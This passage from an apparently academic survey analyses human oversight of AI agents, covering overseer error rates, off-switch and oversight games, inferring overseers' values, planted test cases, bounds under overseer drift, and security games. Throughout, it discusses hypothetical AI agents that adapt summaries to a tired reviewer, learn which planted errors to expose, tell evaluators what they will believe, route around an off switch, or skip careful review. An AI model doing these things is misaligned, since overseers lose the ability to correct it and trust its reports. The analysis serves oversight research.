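When harm can be judged by an outside standard, the overseer's accuracy is easier to test directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether she catches them. If developers also include proposals they know to be good, they can estimate both b and g, with and without the agent's explanations. Good advice should raise 8g − 6b, even if it lowers the approval rate. Manipulation could lower 8g − 6b while raising the approval rate, as when b rises from 0 to 0.9.

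Mitchell and colleagues also propose several checks on the agent and on how people review its work:

- tracking whether its summaries become more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires, which might mean that it is adapting to her fatigue
- comparing its account of what it did with the raw log of its actions
- checking whether reviewers take longer over more complicated work, as they should if they are reading it
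- auditing approvals against an independent measure of quality before using them for training

They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can lose its value once people or systems aim for it. An agent that learned which errors developers tend to plant could help the overseer catch those and mislead her about the rest. Planted errors also work only if someone can say in advance what counts as an error. They can show that a reviewer has started to miss security holes, but not whether an AI was right to persuade her that a faster release is worth the risk.

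## Whether an overseer's response can be known

Every calculation so far has used numbers that describe the overseer, such as g and b, and somebody has to find these out. In the off-switch game, the AI needs these numbers to calculate Δ. The AI in Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game needs to know less. It receives a payoff for each outcome and learns by trial and error whether asking is worthwhile, so it doesn't have to infer what the human wants. But the designer has to know more, including which actions are unsafe, whether the payoffs form a potential game, and whether real overseers will respond like the one in training.

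An AI can also know its overseer's weaknesses better than the designer does. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an AI earns reward when its answer matches an evaluator's. The evaluator makes "learnable mistakes" if, in some cases, the AI's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what she will believe. The paper proves that if she makes such mistakes, a sufficiently capable AI does best to give the answer she will believe. A coding agent might have learned which security holes its reviewer overlooks, while the designer has only last year's estimate of b.

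How hard it is to know the overseer depends on what counts as harm. If the company has an outside standard for harm, it can estimate b by counting. If an action is harmful because the overseer would object to it, the company has to infer her values from her decisions, which also reflect her mistakes.

### Separating values from mistakes

A reviewer approves quick changes to a company's software without asking for security tests. She may care more about speed than security, or she may care about security but be careless. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an AI can't tell which is true from her behaviour alone, however much of it the AI observes.

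"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R, which contains her values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. The AI observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and the paper makes the generous assumption that it knows this policy perfectly. The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π from every reward function will do. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any values. Whatever the AI then does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

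The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The reviewer wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
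- She always picks the option she likes least, and she dislikes everything she does.

Any explanation of the overseer's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. These three explanations contain hardly anything else, so no explanation can be much simpler. Simplicity also doesn't favour an explanation over the version that reverses both the values and the planner. For example, a noisily rational overseer's approvals depend only on U/β, so changing the sign of both U and the noise parameter β leaves every decision the same.

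Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of human values and biases is more complicated than the absurd ones, citing how much people disagree about what is rational. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confident play as a sign that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she was judging the cards or Bob's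 manner. Someone who saw her play when she knew Bob's cards could also tell which goal she had, if they assumed that people with full information try to get what they want.

The same assumption would help with the reviewer. If she reverses an approval as soon as she learns the change leaked data, most people would conclude the approval was a mistake.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds assumptions of this kind into an algorithm. The algorithm models people who plan sensibly except that they may have false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards. It can infer their preferences, beliefs and biases together from their choices. People who were shown the same choices explained them by similar departures from rationality.

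The assumptions have to include the right bias, though. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), inference was far worse when the model treated a biased person as merely noisy than when it accounted for the bias. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see another one. An algorithm that assumes she is only noisy concludes that the nearby reward must be at least nearly as good as the other.

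### What a wrong model costs

An AI with the wrong model of what its overseer wants can lose its reason to defer to her even when she makes no mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error in the AI's reward function makes it believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

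The faulty AI is still uncertain about the human's values, as the off-switch theorem requires. But it rates the risky action above the safe one under both possibilities, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. In 5% of games the AI is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average payoff can't exceed 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever the human does.

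Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it for the same reason. If the engineers hard-code the AI to obey the switch, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any AI that disobeys. But if the faulty AI can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the average is negative again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rest their case for deference on an AI that knows its estimate may be wrong. Carey's AI knows this about one number in its reward function and not about the function itself. (Designs that tolerate a wrong model come in the next section.)

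*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides whether to follow a fallible human's orders. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the human is correct and it chooses the best action given everything her orders have revealed, it does at least as well on average in every round as a robot that always obeys. The robot that uses this model will always obey only if the human is perfectly rational.

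A wrong estimate of β can be harmless if the robot acts on the single set of values that best fits the overseer's orders. If it assumes twice the true β, it infers values twice as large and ranks its options just as it would with the true β. The error can matter if the robot also uses prior beliefs about her values, because β determines how much weight her orders get against those beliefs.

Leaving out something the overseer cares about is more serious than including something irrelevant. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. If a coding agent's model of its reviewer omitted privacy, the agent would treat refusals on privacy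 grounds as random errors and learn to discount them.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of a human's values is missing features. A robot that acts on the best-fitting values should almost always follow a human's first order, since it has no other evidence about her. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have followed too few, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. The test worked in simulation, but the simulated human's values and response function never changed.

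### How accurate a model has to be

Carey's sign error is large. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study the effect of slight errors in the human model in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They quantify the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The negative result holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the human, any set of observed actions and any positive ε. There is always a possible human who stays within ε of the model in every situation and for whom every observed action was the most likely one, yet the squared error in her inferred values is more than half the largest possible. But this human is contrived, because she departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

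Their positive result requires both the true and assumed policies to be strongly log-concave in the human's values. Roughly, if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, valuing chocolate more must never make them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between model and human, where c measures the strength of the log-concavity.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the inferred values. They tested several simulated biases and a policy learned from ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to misjudge gravity. These tests were fairly easy because the algorithm had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that anyone who relied on the bound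 in such a case could infer disastrously wrong values without knowing it. They note that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which proposed learning people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that two sets of values can be numerically close and still rank behaviours in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. With this measure they prove that:

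- No continuous model of behaviour, including noisy rationality, can guarantee an error below 1 once the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts.
- If the model's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5 in tasks where actions affect later states.
- The same limit of 0.5 applies if the model is slightly wrong about how the person's actions change the world.

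A wrong β causes no error at all by this measure, as they had shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The result about continuous models arises from weak preferences. With β = 1, an overseer approves an action worth 0.01 to her about 50.2% of the time and one worth −0.01 about 49.8% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed rates can reverse the inferred preference. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, this is a total failure, although an AI that acted on the reversed preference would make her only about 0.01 worse off.

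These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of them. The result about discounting applies to a reviewer who weighs a fast release now against repairs next year, but not to one who reviews unrelated proposals, because her decision on one doesn't affect the next.

### How many cases it takes to measure b

If the company has an outside standard of harm, it can count how many harmful proposals she approves without needing to know her values. After she has reviewed n harmful proposals, the standard error of the estimate is √(b(1 − b)/n). This is at most 0.5/√n, when b = 0.5, so keeping it to 0.05 or less requires about 100 harmful proposals. The total number of reviews depends on how rare harmful proposals are. The last column uses the 39 seconds that reviewers with a full log took in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

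| Share of proposals that are harmful | Reviews needed for 100 harmful cases | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 108 hours |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,083 hours |

Someone also has to find out which proposals were harmful, including the ones she approved.

The overseer may change over 1,083 hours of reviewing, which is about six months of full-time work. If her b rose steadily by 0.1 over that period, its average would be 0.05 below its current value. Using only the last quarter of the data would reduce this lag to about 0.01 but double the standard error to 0.1.

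Even a standard error of 0.05 is too large for some purposes. In the coding example, the agent stops asking when b passes 5/6. The company needs about 580 harmful cases to distinguish a b of 0.8 from that threshold by two standard errors. Very low rates are even harder to establish. An earlier calculation required an overseer who misses only one risky state in 100,000. The company would have to watch her handle about 300,000 risky states without a miss to show this with 95% confidence.

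Some companies do very little human review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after further filtering. At that rate, collecting 100 harmful cases would take ten weeks even if a fifth of the transcripts people read were harmful, and 38 years if one in 1,000 were.

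Good estimates of an evaluator's error rates let a developer correct for its mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for an AI evaluator that judges from screenshots whether an agent has finished its task. The researchers measured the evaluator's error rates on labelled examples and used them to adjust the training reward. They measured the rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux because they differed between the three.

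In the coding example, a similar correction would estimate the share of harmful proposals as (g − A)/(g − b), where A is the overall approval rate. With g = 1 and A = 0.9, the estimate is 20% if b is 0.5, 25% if b is 0.6 and 50% if b is 0.8. The company therefore has to know b more precisely when the overseer is worse.

### Planting test cases

A company can plant harmful proposals instead of waiting for real ones. A hundred planted cases give a standard error of at most 0.05, however rare real harm is. Airports do this with software that adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to X-rays of passengers' bags, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Many countries require this, partly because real threats are so rare. It also helps airports identify screeners who miss too much.

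Planting harmful cases can change the behaviour the company wants to measure. If one real proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the company adds 100 planted cases to 10,000 real ones, harmful cases become about eleven times as common. Since observers catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common, the measured b will probably be lower than it would be without the tests.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar effect in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts by looking up lines in companies' financial statements. When the true error rate was 30% but the reviewer was led to expect 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. That is a large drop, since nine lookups caught every planted error and one lookup caught only a third. If the company keeps planting cases at the same rate permanently, no one has to correct for this effect, and the extra vigilance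 is a benefit.

Reviewers may also recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. Suppose an overseer with b = 0.5 recognises 30% of the planted cases as tests and refuses them all. She approves half of the rest, so her measured b is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, below her true 0.5. If she approved the obvious tests because she thought them irrelevant, the estimate would be too high.

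*EduPanel* (2026) shows how researchers can hide planted errors well. Twelve experts rated teaching videos with the help of AI scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors, and the changed scores looked just like the others. The researchers kept only the 26 errors that an expert could verify from the video. This makes the test fair but excludes errors that the available evidence doesn't reveal, which an overseer may be most likely to miss.

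Planted cases also need a correct answer that doesn't change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in user studies that people's criteria for correct work by an agent were subjective and shifted over time. A reviewer who disagrees with the answer key may therefore be mistaken or may have different standards. The key itself often comes from other people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

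### Different overseers and new situations

Overseers' average catch rate is much easier to measure than any particular overseer's. Anthropic's study measured its testers' average catch rate to within about one percentage point (one standard error), but one dangerous command per tester is far too little to estimate any individual's rate. A company that wanted 100 harmful cases for each of 20 reviewers would need 2,000 cases, and collecting them would take two million reviews if one proposal in 1,000 is harmful.

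Even when an agent gains on average by asking, it may do better to bypass some people. In the coding example with g = 1, suppose half of the reviewers are careful, with b = 0.3, and half are careless, with b = 0.95. The average is 0.625, so an agent that can't tell them apart gains 1.25 by asking and always asks. An agent that can tell them apart gains 3.2 by asking a careful reviewer and loses 0.7 by asking a careless one, so it asks only the careful ones. A guarantee based on the average would then fail for half of the company.

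Experts can disagree a lot about an AI's work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three human experts looked for major methodological errors in 40 data analyses by AI agents. Their average agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts each used a standard rubric to assess all 280 runs of an AI research system, and their agreement was higher, at 0.67 on a similar scale. The rubric may have helped, but the tasks and the two scales also differ.

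A company can use disagreement between reviewers to help estimate their error rates without an answer key. If two reviewers make mistakes independently, each at rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of proposals. This share is 32% whether e is 0.2 or 0.8, so the company also has to assume that reviewers are usually right. That assumption can fail for harmful proposals, as it did for Anthropic's testers.

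The mistakes may not be independent either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which is about AI judges, discusses methods that, under certain assumptions, can estimate each judge's errors without knowing the correct answers. It warns that combining judges can't expose an error they all share, and cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors overlapped substantially.

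Even a good estimate for one person applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can't list all of an agent's failures in advance, because they design agents to choose their own steps. Suppose an overseer approves 10% of familiar faults and 90% of unfamiliar ones. If nine in ten test cases are familiar, her measured b is 0.18. If a new version of the agent produces equal numbers of both, her b becomes 0.5, although she responds to each kind as before. Training on her approvals could cause the same shift.

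### Modelling what the overseer believes

An overseer's mistakes are less of a problem if the designer knows what she believed when she made them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) start from an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, so people gave it good ratings. A designer who knew what the raters believed could treat those ratings as approval of grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

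In Lang and Forré's model, the overseer cares about a set of features, such as whether a program works. Write r_i for the value she places on feature i, λ_i for how much of it is really present, and ε_i for how much of it she believes is present. Then

true value = Σ λ_i r_i

her rating = Σ ε_i r_i.

The designer has to know the features, their true strengths in everything the AI might do, and the overseer's beliefs about everything she might see. The designer can then learn something about the values r_i from the ratings.

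For example, suppose the reviewer cares about whether a change works and whether it leaks data, but notices a leak only if the agent's summary mentions it. She rates a working change +10. If no summary ever mentions a leak, her ratings are consistent with any value she might place on leaks, so the designer can't learn how much she minds them. If one summary mentions a leak and she rates that working change −30, the designer can infer that a leak is worth −40 to her. A working change with a hidden leak, which she rated +10, is therefore worth −30 by her own values.

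The designer can identify the overseer's values even though the overseer never notices a hidden leak. Lang and Forré prove that this is possible if the true features of everything the AI might do are weighted sums of features the overseer has believed in and rated. If the designer knows nothing beforehand about the overseer's values, this condition is also necessary. When it fails, some change to her values would leave all her ratings the same but alter the true value of something the AI could do.

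This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model makes a strong normative assumption. It allows the overseer to be wrong about what happened, but assumes she rates what she believes happened exactly according to her values. A tired reviewer who clicks "approve" without forming a belief doesn't fit this assumption.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's features and beliefs precisely. They prove that a different model can replace the true one if it meets the identification condition and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI, provided that the AI's features translate linearly into the overseer's in a way that matches her beliefs. This proposal is preliminary and untested. The model of the overseer would also need regular updating,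 because an agent that changed how it wrote its summaries could change what the overseer believes about the same piece of work.

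## Guarantees that ask less of the overseer

If nobody can measure an overseer precisely, a designer can look for guarantees that need less information about her. Several kinds exist, and they replace the assumption that she is rational, stationary and known with other assumptions, such as a limit on how far she drifts. Some of these are almost as hard to meet.

### Adding her condition to the state

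A modeller can make a changing overseer stationary by counting whatever changes her responses as part of the situation, as with the hour for the night-shift reviewer and the workload count in FALCON. In principle, this also works for her trust in the AI or her beliefs about it. If her response depends on the situation s and her condition x, the modeller makes the pair (s, x) the new state, adds a rule for how x changes, and writes her response as a fixed function π(s, x). If both players have identical payoffs, the larger game is still a potential game, so Overman and Bayati's theorems apply to it.

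The larger game takes longer to learn. If x records workload, trust and beliefs at ten levels each, every original state becomes 1,000 states. *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) lists a method for Markov potential games that needs data in proportion to the number of states. With that method, the players would need about 1,000 times as much experience.

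Both players in the Oversight Game see the state, so they also have to see x. A count of requests is easy to record, but the AI can only infer tiredness from how the overseer behaves. Suppose the coding agent's overseer approves every good proposal, and her false approval rate b is 0.1 when fresh and 0.95 when tired. The agent gains 4.4 by asking her when she is fresh and loses 0.7 when she is tired, so it should stop asking once it is about 86% sure that she is tired.

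The agent learns little from the overseer's approvals about whether she is fresh or tired. She approves 82% of all proposals when fresh and 99% when tired, so each approval multiplies the odds that she is tired by only 1.2. An agent that starts at even odds needs ten approvals in a row to become 86% confident that she is tired, and a fresh overseer gives ten in a row about 14% of the time. Her condition may also have changed by then.

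Exact planning with hidden quantities can be extremely hard. Overman and Bayati cite a 2014 proof by Fern and colleagues that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete for an assistant that can see a person's actions but not their goal. This puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof is about the worst case, and approximate methods can still be useful. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero works in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, although it assumes that the person's policy doesn't depend on history.

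### A game that reacts to its players

A modeller can let the whole game depend on the players' current behaviour instead of tracking the overseer's condition. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study potential games whose payoffs and transitions shift with the players' policies. One of their motivating examples is an AI assistant that changes its users' preferences.

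They define a performatively stable equilibrium as a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, provided the game stays as those policies have shaped it. The agent that settled into consulting its tired overseer on about five in six proposals was at such an equilibrium. It could not gain by changing its policy while her error rate stayed the same, although it would have earned 1.04 more per proposal by asking half as often.

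Sahitaj and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists if the game reacts smoothly enough, and that no player could gain more than

(1/(1 − γ)) × (ω_r + γω_p√S/(1 − γ))

by changing alone, even after the game reacts. Here ω_r and ω_p measure how strongly payoffs and transitions react to a change of policy, and S is the number of states. The limit shrinks to zero as the reactions do. In the fatigue example, if reviewing everything raised b to 0.5 instead of 1, the agent would ask every time and fall only 0.08 short of the best policy.

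For long tasks, the limit is often too large to be useful. With ten states, γ = 0.99, ω_r = 0 and ω_p = 0.01, it is about 313, but payoffs between 0 and 1 per step can total at most 100. The game also depends only on the players' current policies, so the model can't represent an overseer who is still tired from yesterday.

### When the players want slightly different things

Overman and Bayati also relax their own assumptions by letting each player's payoff at each step be a shared amount plus a private amount between −κ and κ. They prove that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

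The proof compares each player's value with the value of the shared part alone. These differ by at most κ/(1 − γ), the most that the private amounts can add up to over a whole run. The AI's gain from the switch can therefore exceed the shared gain by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), since this error can occur both before and after the switch. The human's change can fall short of the shared gain by the same amount, so the AI's gain can exceed the human's change by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). The proof doesn't require the AI to change its behaviour in only one state, so the same limit applies to a long series of switches.

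With κ = 0.1, the size of the gridworld's penalty for a question, and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows the human to lose up to 40. That is almost as much as the penalty of 50 for a violation, such as walking into lava. In the gridworld variant where only the AI was penalized for questions and only the human for overseeing, the smallest κ that fits is 0.25. The limit then rises to 100, equivalent to two violations, but the trained players committed none, so the guarantee can be far more pessimistic than the actual outcome.

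A designer could use a related result to decide when the AI may stop asking. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, and the AI gains more than 2δ by playing, then the human gains too. With κ = 0.1, δ is 20, so the AI would need to gain more than 40. But skipping a question saves only 0.1, or 10 over the whole run if the AI skips one at every step. An AI that followed this rule could almost never stop asking, so its overseer would still get the pointless questions the game was meant to avoid.

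These results allow the players' payoffs to differ, but they still compare two AI policies against the same overseer policy. They do not bound the harm that could result if the overseer's policy drifts.

### How much damage drift can do

A standard argument puts an upper bound on that harm. Let R be the largest size of any one-step payoff, and let ε be the largest total-variation change in the overseer's response in any state. Total variation measures how much probability has moved from some reactions to others. If she goes from overseeing a risky state 99% of the time to 98%, the change is 0.01.

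Moving a probability of ε from the best outcome to the worst changes the expected payoff at that step by at most 2εR. It can also lead to a different next state, from which the total future payoff might differ by up to 2R/(1 − γ). So drift at a single step changes the value by at most

2εR + γ × 2εR/(1 − γ) = 2εR/(1 − γ).

The overseer may respond differently at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), so the total change is at most 2εR/(1 − γ)².

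With ε = 0.01, R = 50 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000. But payoffs in the gridworld lie between about −50 and 0, so the total lies between about −5,000 and 0. The bound is about twice the width of that range, so it excludes no possible total. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when no payoff is positive, but without it the bound is still 5,000, about the width of the range.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why bounds of this kind are so loose. The argument lets a fresh share of probability go wrong at every step, until more than 100% of it has gone wrong. They track how much probability the old and new processes still have in common, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t. Applied to a drifting overseer, their bound becomes

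εR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)),

where R is now the gap between the best and worst one-step payoffs. With the same numbers, it is about 2,500, or half the possible range.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. Their case has a good state and a bad state, both permanent except that drift creates a small chance of moving from the good state to the bad one. An oversight equivalent would be a single lapse that causes permanent harm, such as approving a change that gives an attacker control of the system.

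If a lapse affects only the step where it happens, the loss is at most εR/(1 − γ), which is far smaller:

| Change in her response (ε) | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Bound if each lapse affects one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 455 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,513 | 50 |
| 0.12 | 120,000 | 4,658 | 600 |

The last row uses the 12-point difference between the catch rates of Anthropic's testers early and late in a session. Limiting the worst case to one violation requires a drift of at most about 0.0001. Measuring b with a hundred planted test cases gives a standard error of up to 0.05, 500 times that limit, so a company couldn't confirm that its overseer meets it.

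Changing the system helps much more than refining the mathematics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which concerns AI systems that learn from simulators, draws a similar conclusion from Lobel and Parr's result and tries to improve how the simulator learns. In an oversight game, backups, delayed deployment and other ways to undo mistakes would move a system from the third column towards the fourth. Shorter tasks also help. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, Lobel and Parr's bound is 46 out of a possible 500.

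### Learning while the game changes

Another approach assumes that the old equilibrium will stop being one and examines whether the players can keep up with the changes. Jiang and colleagues consider a series of T episodes in which the payoffs and transitions may change from one episode to the next, and they call the total change D. They define dynamic regret as the sum, over all episodes, of how much a player could have gained if only that player had changed strategy.

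For Markov potential games, the bound on dynamic regret grows in proportion to D^(1/5) × T^(4/5), where D is the total change in the game and T is the number of episodes. The bound on the average gap per episode is therefore proportional to (D/T)^(1/5). If the game changes a lot at first and then settles down, D stops growing and the average gap shrinks towards zero. If the game keeps drifting at a steady rate, D/T stays constant and the bound does not guarantee that the gap will close. Because of the fifth root, drift must be 32 times slower to halve the bound on the average gap.

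For a game with ten states, ten steps and two players with two moves each, the bound on the average gap is about 38 × (D/T)^(1/5), ignoring numerical constants and logarithms. If D/T is 0.01, the bound is about 15. But payoffs in the paper's model lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the gap over ten steps can't exceed 10, and the bound again adds no information.

In Jiang and colleagues' method, the players learn an equilibrium, play it for a while, and then start again. If they don't know how fast the game is changing, they also run tests to check whether their strategies are still in equilibrium. These tests can lead to large losses, because a player may have to try a very bad move many times to confirm that it is still bad. To check whether it still needed to ask about some kind of risky action, an AI would have to take that action without asking.

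The method also requires every player to follow it, as in the paper's example of drivers who all obey the same navigation app. Human overseers don't restart their learning on a schedule, so the theorem covers only some of the ways they change. If a tired overseer still reads every request but misses more harm, the modeller can treat this as a change in the rules of the game, because questions now prevent less harm, but the guarantee no longer applies if she stops following the method.

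Learning rules also differ in how well they cope with opposed interests. In the inspection game, where the AI gained from undetected misconduct, two players who adjusted step by step kept cycling. Optimistic gradient descent, in which each player uses its latest payoffs to forecast the next ones, avoids this in fixed zero-sum games. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, prove that it also keeps players near equilibrium in almost every round of a changing zero-sum game if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The inspection game has the same incentives as a zero-sum game, so if both players used this method, they would stop cycling and settle at the equilibrium where the AI misbehaves in 10% of tasks.

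Anagnostides and colleagues also note that a tiny change in payoffs can make the equilibrium jump. The coding agent's switch from always asking to never asking, when b passes 5/6, is one such jump. They handle these jumps by also counting strategies that are only approximately in equilibrium.

Some players may learn too slowly to keep up with even gentle drift. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that a standard family of learning rules can take exponentially long to reach equilibrium, even in a potential game that never changes. Another common method, mirror descent, is exponentially faster. A guarantee that learning players will adapt is therefore of little use unless it specifies how they learn.

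### Planning for the worst overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that an AI might need to know only that its overseer belongs to some class. A designer could then choose the policy that does best with the worst overseer in that class, but this can make the AI stop asking the overseer. Suppose the coding agent knows only that g = 1 and that b is between 0.2 and 0.9. Asking is worth 5.8 with the best overseer and 1.6 with the worst, while acting alone is always worth 2. Under this policy, the agent therefore acts alone even when its overseer is careful.

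The result reverses if the agent is cautious in a different sense and minimises its largest possible regret, which is the most it could lose by choosing wrongly. This agent asks, because asking is at most 0.4 worse than acting alone, while acting alone could be up to 3.8 worse than asking.

Even then, the guarantee against harm is weak. It ensures only that no more than 18 harmful actions will run in every 100 proposals, compared with 20 if nobody oversaw the agent. To lower that limit to one, the designer would have to exclude every overseer with b above 0.05, which requires measuring overseers again.

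The designer could instead limit the harm that the worst overseer can let through. If backups reduce the damage from a harmful proposal from 30 to 3, an overseer who approves everything lets through an average loss of 0.6 per proposal instead of 6. The agent then has no reason to ask, since each question adds a loss of 1. That is acceptable if the backups cover every kind of harm.

### Tests against human attackers

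Robust design has a longer record in security. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a random pattern of patrols, and an attacker who may have watched the patrols picks a target. In 2007, airport police in Los Angeles began using software based on such games. The software modelled attackers as perfectly rational and as knowing the exact patrol probabilities.

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents a method called COBRA that drops both assumptions. It protects the defender against the worst of a range of attacker responses, and it allows for people's tendency to assume that all options are about equally likely when they have seen little evidence. The researchers compared six methods in 2,960 games based on the airport, played by 218 people. The version of COBRA that combined both ideas earned the defender significantly more than the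 existing methods. The theoretically optimal method sometimes did worse against people than simple baselines.

Later work tested whether it is better to model people's mistakes or just guard against them. A method called MATCH guards against them by limiting the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple, β, of the attacker's own loss from it. MATCH had beaten a method based on quantal response, which, like the noisily rational model of an overseer, assumes that people choose better options more often but not always.

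Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) improved the behavioural model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. Their version, SUQR, assumes that people choose using a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, rather than calculating expected values. They fitted the weights to ten games with 33 players. In 100 other games, the model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices 51% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

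The researchers then used SUQR to plan the defender's patrols, in a study with 547 people and 11,102 games. In 22 games chosen for the comparison, it did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other eight. Adding SUQR to MATCH and tuning β nearly closed the gap, with SUQR alone doing better in five games and worse in three. The robust method therefore did better than planning with a poor model of people but worse than planning with a good one, and it improved when the good model was added to it.

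These experiments mostly treated each game separately. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues studied attackers who play repeatedly. They objected that earlier models ignored how attackers adapt after a success or failure, and proposed a model, SHARP, that takes past successes and failures into account. SHARP did better than its rivals in experiments lasting several weeks, and the researchers also tested it with wildlife security experts in Indonesia. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* adds that even plenty of data from the first few rounds may not produce a reliable model.

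All of these people were adversaries looking for gaps in someone else's defences, and the bonus on offer gave them good reason to pay attention. An overseer is on the same side as the designer, and her main problems are boredom, missing information and misplaced trust. We can learn nothing about her from the fitted weights. It probably still holds that a theoretically optimal plan can fail against real people, and that testing it on them is the only way to find out.

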